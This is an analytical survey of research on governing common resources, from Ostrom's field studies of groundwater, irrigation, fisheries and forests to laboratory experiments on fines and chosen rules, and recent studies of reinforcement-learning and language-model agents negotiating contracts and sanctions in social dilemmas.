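The agreement still entitled users to about twice the sustainable amount of water. In 1959 the users of West Basin and neighbouring Central Basin won voters' approval for a public district that could tax pumping. The money paid for water to refill the basins and for a freshwater barrier against the sea. By Ostrom's figures, the West Basin lawsuit cost about $3 million, while building tanks to replace the basin's short-term storage would have cost about $3 billion.

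A model with fixed rules described the pumping race well for about three decades, but that didn't mean the pumpers would never pay for new rules. They wrote the terms themselves, with help from the court, which made further delay risky, appointed the monitor and forced Hawthorne to comply.

### Irrigation systems and fisheries

To compare many groups, Ostrom's colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for those that described the users, their strategies, their rules and the condition of the resource. This gave them data on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

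Eleven of the fishing groups had no organisation. The other 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom reports that all the self-organised systems restricted entry, had rules for sharing out the resource, and monitored and punished rule-breakers. The researchers found no group that used grim trigger, the textbook strategy of permanent retaliation. Repeated dealings may still have helped, since in theory milder punishments can also sustain cooperation.

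*Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (Tang 1989) used the 47 irrigation cases to compare community-run systems with those run by government agencies. The Nobel lecture's figures for this comparison are inconsistent. It says that "40 percent (n = 7)" of 12 government systems performed well, but 7 out of 12 is 58 per cent. It also says that 18 out of 25 farmer-run systems, or 72 per cent, performed well, but the two groups add up to only 37 systems, not 47.

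Tang and Ostrom's *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* reproduces a table from Tang's 1992 book. Of the 14 government systems in the table, 6 had both good maintenance and users who mostly followed the rules. That is 43 per cent, so the lecture's percentage is probably about right and its count wrong. The table also divides the government systems by whether farmers had their own rule-making body along their stretch of canal. The farmer-run figures below come from the lecture, which may have measured performance a little differently.

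| Who ran the system | Performed well | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 18 | 25 | 72% |
| Government, with a local farmers' body | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Government, without one | 0 | 6 | 0% |

If a farmers' body made no difference, a split this favourable to the systems that had one would occur by chance about once in 100 times. Government systems with such a body also did about as well as those that farmers ran themselves. Who owned the main works may therefore have mattered less than whether farmers could make rules for their own part of the canal. Fourteen cases are too few to be confident about this, and farmers who already worked well together may have been more likely to form such bodies.

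The farmers' rules were often more flexible than those in a fixed model. Nineteen of the systems had two sets of rules for sharing water, and in 18 of them the rules were stricter when water was scarce. At Gondalpur in Pakistan, farmers had no formal control over the government's rotation, so they ran an informal rotation that gave extra time to sandy or high fields.

In a larger comparison, Wai Fung Lam studied irrigation systems in Nepal, measuring their physical condition, how much water reached farmers at the far end, and how much the land produced. Systems that farmers governed did better than agency-run systems on all three measures after he controlled for differences in their environment. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes farmers' crude structures of mud, rock, timber and sticks that outperformed an agency's structures of concrete and iron.

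Researchers later expanded the Nepalese database to 229 systems and found the same pattern. They added larger farmer-run systems and smaller government ones, partly to check whether size explained the difference. But nobody assigned systems to farmers or officials at random. Governments may have taken on the places where farmers had found it hardest to cooperate, and statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences.

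### Forests and the value of monitoring

A research network that Ostrom's group helped set up in the 1990s collected similar data on forests in several countries. In one study, Tanya Hayes compared 76 government forests with protected status and 87 others under public, private or communal ownership. Foresters who had supervised measurements on the ground rated the density of each forest on a five-point scale. Hayes found no statistical difference between the two groups' ratings. Protection might still have helped if governments had chosen to protect forests under greater threat, but protected status did not guarantee a denser forest.

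Monitoring by users was a better predictor. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found a strong correlation between monitoring and forest density. The correlation held after they controlled for formal organisation, dependence on the forest and the strength of social ties within the group. Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal found in 152 forests that regrowth was more likely where local enforcement was strong. It was also more likely where the forest had little commercial value and few people depended on it for subsistence, which suggests that some of the successes were comparatively easy.

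Monitoring may keep a forest healthy, but people may also guard a forest more closely when it is already worth guarding. Other studies in the network found that users with the right to harvest were more likely to watch for illegal cutting.

*When the Canals Run Dry* (2017) reached a different result for irrigation in Tajikistan, using interviews with the leaders of 160 water users' associations. In its preliminary results, arrangements for collective choice predicted whether farmers followed the rules, while monitoring and sanctions did not. Leaders may describe their own members too favourably. Groups with the most cheating may also do the most policing, which can hide the benefit of policing in any such comparison.

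### The design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that distinguished successful groups, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. She called these *design principles*, although the users did not necessarily have them in mind. Her account of West Basin illustrates all eight principles.

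| Design principle | West Basin |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A geological survey mapped the basin, and the court listed who had rights |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Rights followed past use, and a tax on pumping paid for refilling |
| Most users can help change the rules | Producers negotiated terms through their association |
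| Monitors are users or answer to them | Users paid two-thirds of the watermaster's budget and could ask the court for a replacement |
| Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | Publicity came first, with legal action available later |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | The association met regularly, and the court kept jurisdiction |
| Government recognises users' right to organise | California let users form associations and special districts |
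| Larger systems work in layers | Local associations, the new district and regional agencies divided the work |

The match is looser than the table suggests. An 18-year lawsuit is neither quick nor cheap, so West Basin met the principle about disputes only after its main dispute was over. Because the principles are so broad, an analyst has considerable freedom in deciding whether a group meets them.

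Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed the principles. According to Ostrom's summary, two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems met most of the principles and failed systems did not. The reviewers found some of the wording too general, so they divided three of the principles in two, for instance by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. Ostrom thought some of the critical studies had read the principles too rigidly. She may be right, but if analysts can always loosen a principle when a successful group doesn't meet it, the principle becomes hard to test.

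Even a well-confirmed list would not show how a group without rules creates its first ones. Ostrom notes that people who already have working rules face entirely different incentives from those who first had to create them. The second-order dilemma arises when the rules are first created, and the origins of many of her longest-lived cases, such as the Swiss alpine meadows, are lost.

### How common success is

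Ostrom wrote that her long-lasting cases showed the feasibility "but obviously not the likelihood" of self-government. Published cases are a poor guide to the success rate because groups that last are easier to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 groups succeed, and researchers find half of the successes but only 2 per cent of the failures. Their sample will contain 50 successes and 18 failures, so the success rate will appear to be 74 per cent when it is really 10 per cent.

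The same bias could distort the comparison with governments, because a farmers' group that collapses may leave no trace, while a badly run government canal still has an office and a budget. The sample would then omit more of the farmers' failures than the government's.

Acheson (2011) says in *Ostrom for anthropologists* that most fisheries largely lack the conditions for users to make their own rules, and that users have dangerously overexploited many stocks as a result. This can be true even though 33 of the 44 groups had organised, because the 44 groups all fished inshore and came from published studies, and having rules does not mean that the rules protected the fish.

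*Governing the Commons* also includes failed or fragile cases, such as fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka. In Acheson's summary of Ostrom's work, groups are more likely to succeed if they are small and similar, trust one another, depend on the resource, care about the future and have the power to change their rules. The type of resource matters too, since users of a groundwater basin, which stays in place and stores water, face different problems from people who chase fish. Not all of these conditions are required, since West Basin succeeded even though its group of users was far from small.

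People also need to gain enough from organising. Tang and Ostrom describe two groups of farmers on the same irrigation project in Thailand. One group got enough water from natural flooding and never organised successfully, despite government encouragement. The other had porous soil and no other source of water, and most of its members followed the schedule and maintained the ditches. In the Philippines, Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi likewise found collective action harder to organise where water was abundant everywhere. It was also harder in large associations and where farmers upstream got much more water than those downstream. They found signs that adequate support from state agencies could overcome these difficulties.

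Clumsy outside support can weaken cooperation. Farmers in the Indian village of Tanrwan were already repairing their channels twice a year and patrolling for illegal diversions when an agency set up a formal society for them in 1978. The agency required a water rotation that did not suit the land, and its officials did not release water on schedule. According to the researcher Nirmal Sengupta, whose account Tang and Ostrom retell, the farmers ended up cooperating less than before.

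A group can lose its powers even after long success. Researchers had long admired Taiwan's irrigation associations as examples of cooperation between state and community. In 2020 the government turned all 17 of them into offices of a state agency, as Lam, Tang and Tang recount in *Bureaucratising Co-production*.

Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Ostrom explains that the limits users had set on entry and harvesting lost their legal standing, but governments lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones. In practice, the resources became open to anyone. Hardin's model could then describe a forest quite accurately, although it would have been wrong about the same forest when the villagers still had the power to keep people out.

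## Experiments in which people choose their own rules

If farmers make their own rules and prosper, a field study cannot easily show whether the rules helped or the farmers already worked well together. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs, decide who may talk to whom, and form groups at random. They usually pay participants according to their results, and keep them anonymous so that old friendships and grudges don't affect their choices.

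### Talk and fines in a shared pool

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people can keep commitments that no outside authority enforces. They used the common-pool game in which eight players put a total of 64 tokens into the pool in equilibrium but would earn the most if they put in 36. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64, so they earned less than the theory predicted.

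After ten rounds of this, some groups could meet face to face before each player returned to a terminal and decided in private. Nobody could enforce a promise, so the theoretical prediction stayed the same. Players learned the group's total after each round but not who had broken an agreement. Even so, they often agreed on a joint plan and kept to it, and when the total was too high they scolded the unknown offenders. Ostrom reports that repeated discussion was extremely successful in raising joint earnings. Discussion did not change how the players' choices determined their earnings, so this result suggests that the standard model is wrong about what people care about as well as what they can change.

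Other players could pay a fee to fine someone but could not discuss it. A player interested only in money would never pay, yet players imposed many fines, mostly on people who overused the pool. A few fines looked like revenge by players who had been fined earlier. Overuse fell, but players spent so much on fees and fines that their net earnings fell substantially.

The best results came from groups that could talk and then decide whether to have fines. Those that adopted fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum after paying for them. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of 39 experiments, report that 56 per cent of the groups adopted fines. On their scale, where 0 is the equilibrium and 100 is the best possible result, groups with fines reached 84 after costs and groups without them reached 28. (The figures of 84 and 90 agree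 if the equilibrium earns a little under 40 per cent of the maximum.) But the groups decided for themselves, so those that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, again including Ostrom, later built a version in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking helped more than penalties did.

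Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) ran a similar game in Colombian villages where people depended on local resources. Participants decided how much time to spend in a forest. After ten rounds, people in five villages could talk to one another. In five other villages, the experimenters announced a rule that limited everyone to the amount that was best for the group. Each person had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and the experimenters kept any penalty private. Participants under this rule took more from the forest than those who could talk.

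Ostrom links the result to other studies in which outside regulation "crowded out" voluntary cooperation. But the rule was also very weak, since a penalty would have to be more than 16 times the gain from cheating to deter someone who cared only about money. The villages also differed in two ways, since one set could talk and the other had the rule. A village that adopted the same rule for itself might have done just as badly.

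### Paying for enforcement and for cooperation

Toshio Yamagishi tested the second-order dilemma in a 1986 experiment. Players could pay into a separate fund used to punish whoever contributed least to a public good, and many did.

Dannenberg and Gallier describe a similar scheme that James Andreoni and Laura Gee (2012) used with groups of four. Players received extra money and decided how much of it to put towards a system that would punish the lowest contributor. Punishing only one person can be enough, because each player then has a reason to give slightly more than the lowest of the others, until everyone gives everything. If the payments reached a threshold, the system ran for the remaining rounds. Otherwise the players got their money back. The system was funded by 85 per cent of groups. These groups contributed 95 per cent of their money to the public good on average and earned more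 than the other groups, even after paying for the system.

The threshold and the refund made this an easier problem than the one Bates had in mind, so the result is weak evidence about unions or large commons.

Andreoni and Hal Varian (1999) let players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to pay each other for cooperating. The promises increased cooperation, but not to the full cooperation that theory predicted. Jackson and Wilkie's later result was more pessimistic because their players could also promise payments that depended on their own actions, which Andreoni and Varian had not allowed. If A in Jackson and Wilkie's public-good example could offer 1.1 only for B's contribution, the trick would backfire, because B would not contribute and A would get 1 instead of 2.

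### Moving to a group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose their group as well as their contribution. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later used the design with language models. The 84 participants played in seven sets of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round they chose between an ordinary public goods game and one with a *sanctioning institution*, which let them punish or reward one another for their contributions. Everyone had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and received another 20 afterwards. Members of the sanctioning group could spend some of the second 20 on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

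| | Share of participants | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, with sanctions | 37% | 13.0 | 39.2 |
| First round, without | 63% | 7.2 | 44.3 |
| Last round, with sanctions | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 |
| Last round, without | 7% | 3.2 | 41.9 |

Each member would earn 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, so the sanctioning group was close to the best possible result by the last round. The experiment multiplied contributions by 1.6 regardless of group size, so in a group of twelve each token returned only 0.13 to its contributor. A member who kept all 20 tokens gained about 17, and six punishment tokens were enough to cancel that gain. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, and the rest left that expense to others.

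The early members earned about 5 tokens less in the first round than people who stayed out. An analyst who assumed selfish players would have expected nobody to punish, and so no difference between the two groups. The others could wait before joining because everyone saw the results of both groups after every round, whereas few villages can see what an otherwise identical village earns under different rules.

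Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. They used the original software and instructions, and set three tests in advance. By the last round, most participants had to be in the sanctioning group, and its members had to contribute more and earn more than the others. The results met all three tests in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants ended up in the sanctioning group, and its members earned only slightly more. In Warsaw, 83 per cent did, but the difference in earnings was not statistically significant.

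The reluctance to join at the start did not replicate, since between 53 and 69 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the first round. The early losses replicated in every laboratory, with the sanctioning group earning less in the first few rounds but more on average later. In the last round, the Zurich group contributed nearly everything, while the Valencia group contributed just over half and still passed all three tests. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to places with different cultural traditions.

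### Refusing to carry free riders

Members of Gürerk's sanctioning group did not share their earnings with people who stayed out, whereas a climate treaty also benefits countries that refuse to sign it. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) studied this harder case with groups of four. In each round, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The willing players then learned how many they were and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required unanimous approval. Outsiders could contribute any amount.

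In one version, each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player. If each player has one unit and all four join the organisation, each gets 1.6, ignoring any running costs. If only three join, each of them gets 1.2, which is still more than the 1 they would have without the organisation. The outsider keeps a unit and also collects 1.2, for a total of 2.2. In theory the three should go ahead even though the outsider gets more, just as two of the five agents should pay for an enforcement scheme that benefits all five.

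Players often refused to form an organisation. According to Dannenberg and Gallier, groups formed one 43 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of those organisations included everyone. When the return was higher, groups formed one 61 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent included everyone. As players gained experience, they more often rejected profitable organisations that left someone out, so inexperience does not explain these rejections. They may have resented the outsider, or they may have been bargaining, since someone who expects to free-ride gains nothing if the organisation never forms.

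A rule that takes effect only when everyone accepts it gives each person a veto, but it may be less fragile than that suggests if people dislike carrying free riders. David McEvoy and colleagues (2015) let groups of six vote on how many members an organisation would need in order to form. The groups chose to require all six 77 per cent of the time, and when they did, the organisation formed 91 per cent of the time.

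### Voting for the wrong game

Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher (2010) asked groups of four to choose one of three public goods games. Voting was optional and cost money, and it continued until all the voters agreed. The group then had to play the chosen game for ten rounds.

| Game | Groups choosing it | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 62% | 27% |
| Players can reward one another | 25% | 43% |
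| Players can punish one another | 13% | 81% |

Games with higher contributions also had higher average earnings, so the most popular game was the least profitable. When the experimenters made rewards and punishments more powerful, 85 per cent of groups chose rewards and none chose punishment. These groups chose only once, whereas Gürerk's participants chose 30 times.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster (2018) ran an experiment similar to the earlier sections' example of an enlarged game, in which players vote on a costly fine. Groups of six could vote to replace a prisoner's dilemma with a game in which every payoff was lower, but the payoffs for defecting fell most. Cooperation was the dominant strategy in the new game, and mutual cooperation there paid more than mutual defection in the old one. A player who reasoned backwards from the last stage would vote for the change, but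 only 46 per cent did. Those who played the new game cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 36 per cent in the old one. When groups could vote again every round, the share playing the new game rose from 55 to 90 per cent.

Dannenberg and Gallier found a similar pattern across the literature: between a third and two-thirds of people or groups typically adopt a helpful rule when they first vote, and often more than 80 per cent do after repeated votes. Adoption is less likely when the rule has a fixed cost or still leaves free riders better off. In an experiment by Scott Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), about half the groups adopted a rule in the first round when it was free, and all of them did in the second. When the rule had a fixed cost, no group adopted it at first and only half ever did.

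A model with fixed rules therefore predicts too little cooperation for experienced groups. If the model instead lets perfectly calculating players choose the rules, it predicts too much cooperation for beginners, because many of them reject rules that would benefit them.

### Choosing a rule or receiving it

People who vote for a fine may cooperate more because of the fine, because they were more cooperative already, or because they chose it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated these effects in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four for ten rounds, with changing partners. Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine reduced the defector's payoff from 60 points to 48, just below the 50 for mutual cooperation.

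In randomly chosen groups, the computer ignored the vote and decided at random whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided. The experimenters could then compare people who had voted the same way and were playing the same game. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round.

| Player's vote and the result | Group's vote decided | Computer decided |
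|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine and got it | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against the fine but got it | 41% | 42% |
| Voted for the fine but did not get it | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against the fine and avoided it | 15% | 4% |

Overall, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 4 of those points to differences between the voters, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group's having chosen it. (Their own cooperation rates give 35 and 15 for the last two, which makes no practical difference.)

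The fine turned the dilemma into an assurance game, in which the best choice depends on what the partner does. A player who expects the partner to cooperate with probability p gets 50p + 10(1 − p) by cooperating and 48p + 40(1 − p) by defecting, so cooperation pays more only if p is above about 94 per cent. Even in groups that chose the fine, only 72 per cent of players cooperated in the first round after the vote, so defecting would have earned a player more money on average that round.

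Players may have cooperated more after a successful vote because they learned from it that others wanted to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with another 148 students, telling some that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer then imposed it, 62.5 per cent of those who had voted for it cooperated, still well below 82 per cent. By this comparison, information about the votes explains only about a fifth of the effect of choosing. The vote may also have helped players coordinate on cooperation, much as Basu thinks a law can work by changing expectations.

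The evidence for the effect is weaker at the level of whole groups. Only 23 groups had tied votes, which allow a fair comparison between fines that groups chose and fines that the computer imposed. Cooperation in those groups averaged 52 per cent with a chosen fine and 44 per cent with an imposed one, but the difference was not reliably significant. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the original finding with a different statistical method but reports no effect in another experiment, where people worked for pay that did not depend on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule may therefore matter mainly when people's results depend on one another.

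In the experiments that Dannenberg and Gallier reviewed, choosing a rule made little difference when the rule was strong enough to make cooperation the only equilibrium. In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006), people contributed 96 per cent under a deterrent fine they had chosen and 93 per cent under one they had not. Choosing usually mattered more when the rule was weaker. In Feld and Tyran's 2002 experiment, the fine was too small to make contributing worthwhile, like the fine of 0.5 in the suspects' game. People contributed 71 per cent when their group chose this fine and 38 per cent when the experimenters imposed it. A similar study in China found no difference.

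Letting people choose also means that some groups reject the rule, and these groups often do worse than groups that never had the option. Comparing only the groups that adopted the rule would leave out this effect. In Feld and Tyran's experiment, groups that rejected the fine contributed 24 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in groups that had no choice. Dannenberg and Gallier therefore conclude that letting people choose is not necessarily better than imposing a rule.

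### What the experimenter supplies

In all these experiments, participants chose from rules the researchers had written. They could adopt a fine with a mouse click, whereas the fishers at Alanya had to devise their lottery themselves. The results are therefore much better evidence of how often people accept a ready-made rule than of how often they would come up with one.

The rule people choose can also depend on which options they are offered. Most of Gürerk's participants ended up in a group where anyone could punish anyone. Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams (2017) offered this arrangement alongside two others in which members first said what everyone should contribute. In one of these, all members could punish, and in the other they elected someone to do it. Almost nobody chose Gürerk's arrangement, and within a few rounds nearly everyone had joined one of the other two.

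Some experiments let players decide more of the rule. James Walker and colleagues (2000) let users of a common pool propose a limit for each member and then vote on the proposals. Groups adopted one about half the time. Most of the adopted proposals gave everyone the same limit, and nearly nine in ten of those set it at the best level for the group. A later experiment by Margreiter and colleagues gave some users higher costs than others. Groups with unequal costs adopted a proposal 32 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for groups with equal costs. These players had to find a fair division, which is closer to what real herders face. But the experimenters had already decided that a rule would consist of individual limits and that the software would apply them.

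Enforcement is also far easier in a laboratory. Players in Gürerk's experiment paid for punishment themselves, but the computer showed them exactly what everyone had contributed and always collected the penalty. When Andreas Nicklisch and colleagues (2016) made the displayed contributions wrong half the time, fewer people chose to play with punishment, and those who did gained less from it. In an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues (2011), members of an organisation who broke a promise to contribute faced only an 80 per cent chance of punishment. When the organisation needed all ten players to join, compliance fell from 87 per cent of members in the first round to 63 per cent in the last. Software enforced the rules in these experiments, and players could not bribe it, so the experiments do not test Hurwicz's concern about corrupt guards.

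## Experiments that offer AI agents a way to change the game

Early experiments that put learning AI agents into social dilemmas usually kept the rules fixed. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program plays a game many thousands of times and comes to favour the actions that earned it more reward. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. Firing earns no reward directly. The agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often as apples became scarce. Agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complex strategies, fired more at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, a hunting game that requires close coordination, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Greater ability therefore helped or hurt cooperation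 depending on the game, and the agents could not choose a different game.

### Gifts and contracts between learning agents

In 2020 Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced *gifting*, which lets one agent give reward to another. In one version gifts come out of the giver's own reward, and in another they come from a fixed allowance (*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, 2026). Gifts can help in a stag hunt, where learning agents often settle for foraging because an agent that hunts alone does badly. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) points out that one agent can use gifts during training to make hunting less risky for the other.

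Gifts don't change the equilibria of a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Agent A would like agent B to cooperate in the hope of receiving one, but once B has cooperated, A gains nothing by paying. Gifts can create new equilibria in a repeated game, because an agent can make its later actions depend on whether it received a gift.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, moved the promise to before the game. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the agents accept it. They then play the base game and can still take any action. The software makes the payments automatically, so an agent can defect if it decides that doing so is worth the payment, but it can't refuse to pay. Their example subtracts 3 from every payoff in the suspects' game and uses the contract with t = 1.5, which makes cooperation dominant.

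They prove that such contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in every subgame perfect equilibrium, provided that the choice of contracts is wide enough, only one agent can make proposals, and each agent votes as though its own vote were decisive. The proposer can keep the entire gain. In the suspects' game, the highest total is 4 and B would get 1 without a contract, so A can charge B 1 for signing and end up with 3. If more than one agent can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

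The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so self-interested agents leave it to others. An agent may accept a contract that rewards it for each piece of waste it removes, but none would sign one that merely required it to clean. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can give the cars reward for holding back.

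In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that trained separately or could only give gifts ended up with poor results, while groups with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes. Contracts worked less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents, because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents first under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. In the more complex games, groups trained this way nearly always earned at least as much as a single program that controlled all the agents. The exception was a two-agent game with so many apples that the agents had little conflict of interest.

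The experimenters set many of the rules themselves. They decided that a Cleanup contract would pay for removing waste, and let the agents agree on a price between 0 and 0.2.

### Language models that write their own terms

A *language-model agent* is an AI system that uses a large language model to act on its own over several steps. It can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and draft a contract for that game without special training. Tewolde and colleagues used this ability to compare several devices across the same games and models.

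Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Against a rival who charges 5, a seller does better by charging 4, and the same reasoning leads both down to 2, though each would get 5 if both charged 5. In the fourth, a trust game, an investor decides whether to invest more in a business while its owner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests more and the owner shares. But the owner always does better by keeping the money, so a rational investor doesn't invest more, and each gets 4.

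The six agents, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points and hid the games' names to keep the models from recalling textbook answers. They ran nearly every possible combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

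For contracts and mediators, every agent first wrote a proposal. The agents then approved as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most approvals won. Each agent could still refuse to sign the winning contract or to delegate to the winning mediator. For repetition and reputation, the experimenters set the rules, including an 80 per cent chance of another round.

The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

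| Device | Equal mix of models | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An analyst using only the payoff tables would have predicted 0, which was nearly right for agents without a device but far off for agents who could write contracts. All four devices can support full cooperation in theory, but their results differed widely in practice.

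Reputation did worst. In the public goods and traveler's games, models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before anyone had a reputation to respond to. Models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Cooperation fell further when models learned about a partner's earlier partners, although in theory this information should help.

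Contracts left the agents with an easier decision than mediators did. Once agents had signed a good contract, cooperating was the better choice, whereas GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. Contracts could still confuse weaker models. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added as a check, contracts were the only device that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

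The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Gemini's average was higher than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, which is possible because contracts move payoffs between players. Claude was sometimes too generous towards models that defected.

### Selection and the quality of the proposals

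Tewolde and colleagues calculated the last column of the table without further play. They began with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more, to imitate users switching to better-performing models. No model changed its behaviour, so a result near 1 describes the mix that selection favours.

Without a device, selection made outcomes worse. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so the others exploited it and its share shrank. With a mediator, GPT-4o did badly for the opposite reason, averaging only 0.24, while both versions of Gemini averaged above 0.85. As GPT-4o's share fell, the remaining models met more partners who delegated. The ranking could change during selection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was second-best in the equal mix but second-worst by the end.

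Most of the agents' proposals worked. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, though the rate was roughly 22 per cent lower in the other two games. Of the proposed contracts, 94 per cent in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperating never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Contracts were harder to design for the trust game because its two players have different roles and need different incentives. Claude's contracts succeeded there 83 per cent of the time, and the other models' between 50 and 67 per cent.

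A group needed only one good draft contract, provided its members recognised it as good. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and agents accepted the winning contract even more often. People in the voting experiments were slower to adopt helpful rules, but the comparison is rough because Tewolde and colleagues' agents chose a free, perfectly enforced contract, while the people often faced a rule with a fixed cost.

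### Agents that must pay for enforcement

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a harder task, adapted from Gürerk's experiment, in which participants choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. They kept the original token amounts and prices for rewards and punishments. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. The agents saw anonymous records of what everyone had done but could not talk to one another. The last five rows of the table show *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

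| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Time in the sanctioning group | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
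| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

The best possible average was again 52, and everyone would earn 40 if nobody contributed. The average human contribution in Gürerk's experiment was 18.3, so only Llama matched people. The reasoning models contributed less than the others, and three of the five spent most rounds outside the sanctioning group. One o1-mini agent explained that it could maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing where no one could sanction it.

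The claim that reasoning corrupts cooperation oversimplifies these figures. As o3-mini used more reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6, but its earnings fell, and at high effort it earned less than it would have if no agent had contributed or punished anyone. Because o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each played only once, their results could easily have been different.

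To enforce cooperation, Gürerk's human participants used more punishment than reward, but every model preferred rewards. Rewards take more tokens to have the same effect. In a group of seven, six punishment tokens cancel the gain from keeping everything, but making a full contribution equally attractive would take 16 reward tokens. Groups of Llama agents did well anyway because they contributed heavily without much pressure, so their results don't show how they would cope with a determined free rider.

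Other tests have found that sanctions can fail with language models. The option to punish usually raises contributions in human experiments, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that it lowered final-round contributions in four of nine models, in one case by about half of the amount the agents could contribute. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of punished agents in a simulated town, though one agent whose prompt directed it to commit crime was responsible for most of the offences.

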